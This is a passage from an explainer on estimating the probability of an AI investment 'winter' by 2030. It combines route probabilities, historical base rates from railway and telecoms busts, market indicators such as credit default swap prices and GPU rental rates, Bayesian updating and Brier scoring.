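| Political or military shock | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.25% |

The last column adds up to 14.6%, but the sum counts a winter twice if two routes would each have caused it. If the routes were independent, the chance that none of the four caused a winter would be 0.9475 × 0.964 × 0.965 × 0.9775, or 0.862, so the chance of a winter would be about 14%.

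Small changes in the inputs change the total a lot because each route multiplies three of them. Raising every input by 0.1 would bring the total to about 30%, and lowering every input by 0.1 would bring it to about 4%. Few people could justify choosing 0.3 over 0.4 for any of these steps, so the calculation is no more precise than the base rates. It is more useful for finding where two forecasters disagree. One who says 5% and another who says 30% may agree about revenue and differ only on whether the hyperscalers would cut their spending.

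### Why the routes aren't independent

One kind of trouble often causes another. A capability stall would hurt revenue, and poor revenue makes lenders nervous. On December 4, 2026, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose to a record after a report that OpenAI, Oracle's largest AI customer, had missed a revenue target, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*.

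Dependence between the routes can lower or raise the total. If the four results in the last column are right, the total must be between 5.25% and 14.6%. It would be 5.25% if the smaller routes led to a winter only when a revenue shortfall would have caused one anyway, and 14.6% if no two routes led to a winter together.

But the results in the last column may be too low, because two triggers can do more damage together than separately. When one neocloud fails, a stronger company can borrow money and take over its sites, but not if credit has dried up as well. Suppose a credit squeeze accompanies 60% of revenue shortfalls, and each still has a 35% chance overall. Then both happen 21% of the time, and each happens alone 14% of the time. In the table, a shortfall leads to a winter 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5) and a squeeze 10% of the time. If the two together lead to one 33% of the time, their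 combined contribution is:

0.21 × 0.33 + 0.14 × 0.15 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 10.4%

With independent routes it was 8.6%. The total for all four routes rises from 14% to about 16%.

The adjustment is correct only if the original 0.3 described a revenue shortfall with credit still available. A forecaster who already allowed for nervous lenders when choosing 0.3 would be counting them twice. Recording what was assumed about the other routes when choosing each number helps prevent this. Hendler argues that winters need several conditions at once, so combinations probably deserve more thought than single triggers.

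### Comparing the result with past booms

The illustration gives 14%, just below the starting range of 15–20% from past winters and investment booms, partly because the list of routes is incomplete. For instance, it leaves out a bust caused by over-ordering and a fall in spending because chips had become much cheaper. Allowing 3% for everything not on the list raises the estimate to about 16%.

Spending more than halved after the two early British railway booms and the American telecoms boom, and in two of those three cases it stayed that low for at least two years. The table uses chances of 0.4 to 0.6 for this step, a little below the historical rate of two in three. That seems defensible because chips need replacing sooner than track or fibre.

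If a winter can't begin before 2028, a 14% chance over the three years to the end of 2030 is about 4.9% a year. AI has had two winters in 70 years, or 2.9% a year. The illustration's yearly rate is therefore higher than the average since 1956, which is reasonable during a debt-funded boom.

If the routes had given 3% or 50%, the forecaster would need a specific reason for being so far from the base rates. Without one, some of the inputs are probably wrong.

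### Six indicators to follow

The most direct indicator is the announced spending plans of the largest companies. The four largest spenders update theirs with their quarterly results, and Fitzgerald's most recent total for 2026 is $720–740 billion. Such plans give a fairly reliable but late warning. In the telecoms bust, companies cut their plans mostly in 2001, after their shares had collapsed but before most of the fall in spending.

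Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, change daily. A common measure is the price of a credit default swap (CDS), which is insurance against a borrower's default. At a price of 100 basis points, insuring $100 of debt costs $1 a year. Oracle's five-year CDS stood at 385 basis points on December 4, up from below 80 a year earlier, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* ("Shares celebrate, the credit market warns"), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de. Another article there, *KI-Schulden* (2026) ("AI debts"), gives 1,314 for CoreWeave on November 25 and a record 93.7 for Alphabet on November 20.

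Dividing the CDS price by the share of the loan that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If they would lose 60%, Oracle's price implies a 6.4% chance each year (3.85 ÷ 0.6), and more than one chance in four over five years. A similar calculation from market data gave 68% for CoreWeave. These figures are probably too high, because CDS sellers also charge for bearing the risk. A few trades can also move the price.

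Interest rates on risky telecoms bonds rose during 2000, before telecoms spending fell. But they had also jumped in 1998, and spending kept growing for two more years. In late 2026, financially strong companies could still borrow at much lower rates than weak ones, so a rise in the price of Alphabet's credit default swaps (insurance against default) to Oracle's recent levels would be much more worrying than another record high for CoreWeave's.

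Rents for AI chips should react quickly to a glut. The research firm SemiAnalysis updates its indexes for three Nvidia chips hourly, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In the spring of 2026, the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rents for one of them, the H100, had risen 40%. In early December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, the firm reported that contract rents for the newer B300 and GB300 chips had dropped 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts.

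Other reports are gloomier. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* (roughly, "Is the AI computing market turning?") summarises The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in which one executive said that rents on some multi-year contracts had fallen 30–40% within weeks. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* cites a report that SpaceX cut its prices for smaller customers by 20–35% and that Anthropic wouldn't renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips.

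Chip rents could also be falling for reasons other than weak demand. On November 16 the US government barred Chinese companies from renting the best Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Operators in Southeast Asia then began selling chips they had installed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). The same servers cost about three times as much in China as in the United States, so some demand remains but can't legally be met. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out computing and benefits from high prices, says rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected ones. SpaceX's reported price cuts applied to small blocks, which is consistent with his claim.

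A forecaster who tracks chip rental prices should stay with one series. In mid-October, H100s cost $2.74 an hour in completed deals and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Switching from advertised to actual prices would therefore show a 22% fall even if neither price had changed. The nearest equivalent in the telecoms boom was the wholesale price of network capacity, which fell before the bust but had also been falling while investment was growing. Some decline in rental prices is normal as chips age, so the warning sign would be a fall much faster than usual.

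Growth in cloud revenue tends to react late. American telecoms revenue was still rising in 2001, a year after investment peaked. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group's finding that cloud revenue reached $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its growth rate had risen for twelve quarters in a row. A fall in that rate wouldn't necessarily mean weaker demand. Quarterly revenue was about $59.5 billion higher than a year earlier, and the same increase by the third quarter of 2027 would be growth of only 35%. Growth below 35% would mean that revenue had risen by fewer dollars than it did the year before.

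The time between funding rounds shows how easily start-ups can raise money. Huxiu puts the median gap at 7 months in 2026, against 15 months in 2021. This measure is almost bound to lag, because nobody can record a gap until the next round closes. A start-up that never raises money again doesn't appear in the data, so the median could stay short while many companies were failing. Huxiu's analysts also combined the gap with four other funding measures into a "temperature", which was 2.43 in 2026 and −0.13 in 2021, the latter close to the average for the period. Private AI investment fell 28% in the two years after 2021, so an average temperature does not rule out a fall in investment.

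Cancelled data-centre leases have already caused one false alarm. In February 2025, analysts at TD Cowen found that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts", possibly because it was worried about overbuilding (Fortune, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers analyst says*, 2025). Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports that the analysts later found Google taking over capacity abroad and Meta taking it over in the United States. Spending by all three companies then reached new records.

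Cancellations in 2026 are also hard to interpret. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that 16 American projects were cancelled in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, but attributes the cancellations to local opposition. Some contracts let a tenant leave if the site is late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026). Microsoft let a rental agreement with Oracle lapse because the chips were too old, according to Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. But Oracle says other customers are renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at higher prices.

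Companies leased a record 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide in the third quarter, according to figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). Construction is more erratic. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found from satellite images that American developers started 28% less capacity in the third quarter than in the second, but that October was the second-busiest month on record.

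The warning levels in this table are judgements.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Latest value | Reading that would count | Timing in earlier busts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending plans | Company results, quarterly | $720–740 billion for 2026 | Lower total for 2027, blamed on weak demand | After shares, before most of the fall in spending |
| Credit spreads | Market data firms, daily | Oracle 385, Alphabet 94 | Alphabet above 200 for a month | Before, with a false alarm in 1998 |
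| Chip rents | SemiAnalysis, hourly | B300 contracts down 10% in November | Down 30% in six months, including large blocks | Before, but also falling during the boom |
| Cloud growth | Synergy, quarterly | 55% | Below 35% in late 2027 | After |
| Time between funding rounds | Occasional studies, such as Huxiu's | 7 months | More than 13 months | Probably after, but no good record |
| Cancelled leases | Analysts' notes, irregular | No reliable total | Several finished sites that no other tenant wants | No comparable record |

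Tracking more indicators makes a false alarm more likely. If each of six indicators had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 47%. Wang and Chen list this problem, called multiple testing, among the weaknesses of bubble research. Choosing the warning levels in advance helps, because otherwise a forecaster can always find one chart that looks bad.

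### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a new signal should move a forecast. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a signal is if a winter is coming than if it isn't. A 14% forecast has odds of 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.163. If a signal is three times as likely before a winter, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 0.488, which is a probability of 0.488 ÷ 1.488, or about 33%.

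The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 140 would contain a winter. The signal would appear in 60% of those (84) and in 20% of the other 860 (172), for a total of 256. Of those 256 futures, 84, or 33%, contain a winter, so a winter is still less likely than not even after a fairly strong warning.

If the signal doesn't appear, the forecast should fall from 14% to about 7.5%, because the signal's absence is half as likely before a winter (40%) as otherwise (80%). Forecasters who update only on bad news will end up far too pessimistic.

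The likelihood ratio is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose a signal came before three of four past busts and also appeared in one of four booms that ended well. The ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. Finding the signal in one more of the good booms would lower the ratio to 1.5 and the updated forecast to about 20%. With a ratio of 6, the forecast would be 49%. Most of the six indicators have fewer than eight comparable cases, so a forecaster should try several ratios and report the range.

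A signal should also change the forecast only if the old forecast didn't already account for it. Anyone who chose 35% for a credit squeeze in December 2026 probably knew about Oracle's borrowing costs, so using those costs to update the forecast would count the same evidence twice.

### Scoring the forecast

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions it is:

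(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if no winter starts | Score if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 14% | 0.0196 | 0.7396 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to report their honest estimate. If the true chance is 14%, a forecast of 14% has an expected score of about 0.120, compared with 0.129 for a forecast of 5% and 0.146 for a forecast of 30%.

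A single result can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones. If no winter comes, a forecast of 5% will score better than one of 14%, even if 14% was right. Scoring the forecasts also takes a long time, because nobody could confirm before early 2032 that a winter had started in 2030.

Forecasters can learn faster by adding related questions that resolve within months, such as whether the four largest spenders will plan to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, whether Oracle will lose its investment-grade rating by June, or whether cloud growth will exceed 50% next quarter. A forecaster's average score over twenty or thirty such questions is much better evidence of their judgement than the result of a single forecast, especially if it is compared with the score they would have got by using base rates alone. A good average still doesn't prove that they can forecast a rare event several years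 away.

### Common errors

People often change their definition of the event without noticing. For example, a forecaster might give a 14% probability that investment will halve, then claim to have been right when AI shares fall 40%. People can also switch data sources. Bain's $780 billion for 2026 covers five companies and Fitzgerald's total covers four, so someone who switched from Bain's to Fitzgerald's would record a fall of at least 5% even if no company had cut its investment. A forecast should name the data that will decide whether it was right.

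Counting one signal several times causes a larger error. On December 4, the report about OpenAI's revenue pushed up the cost of insuring Oracle's debt, sent Oracle's shares down 7.8%, and lowered AI share prices around the world. Someone who treated the revenue miss, the rise in insurance cost and the fall in share prices as three separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 14% to 81%. If the market moves were only reactions to the revenue news, all three should count as one signal, which raises the probability to 33%.

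A fall in share prices is evidence about whether a winter is coming, and it should have its own likelihood ratio. Suppose a 40% fall in AI shares comes before 90% of winters but also happens in 45% of futures without one. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability of a winter from 14% to about 25%, whereas treating the fall as the winter itself would raise it to 100%.

Many forecasters give a date without a probability. "The bubble will burst in 2027" can't be scored properly, because nobody knows whether its author meant 30% or 90%. A forecaster who puts the total chance of a winter at 14% could instead split it into 3% for one starting in 2028, 5% for 2029 and 6% for 2030. If 2028 then passed without spending falling to half its peak, and nothing else had changed, the chance of a winter starting in the next two years would be 11 ÷ 97, or about 11%.
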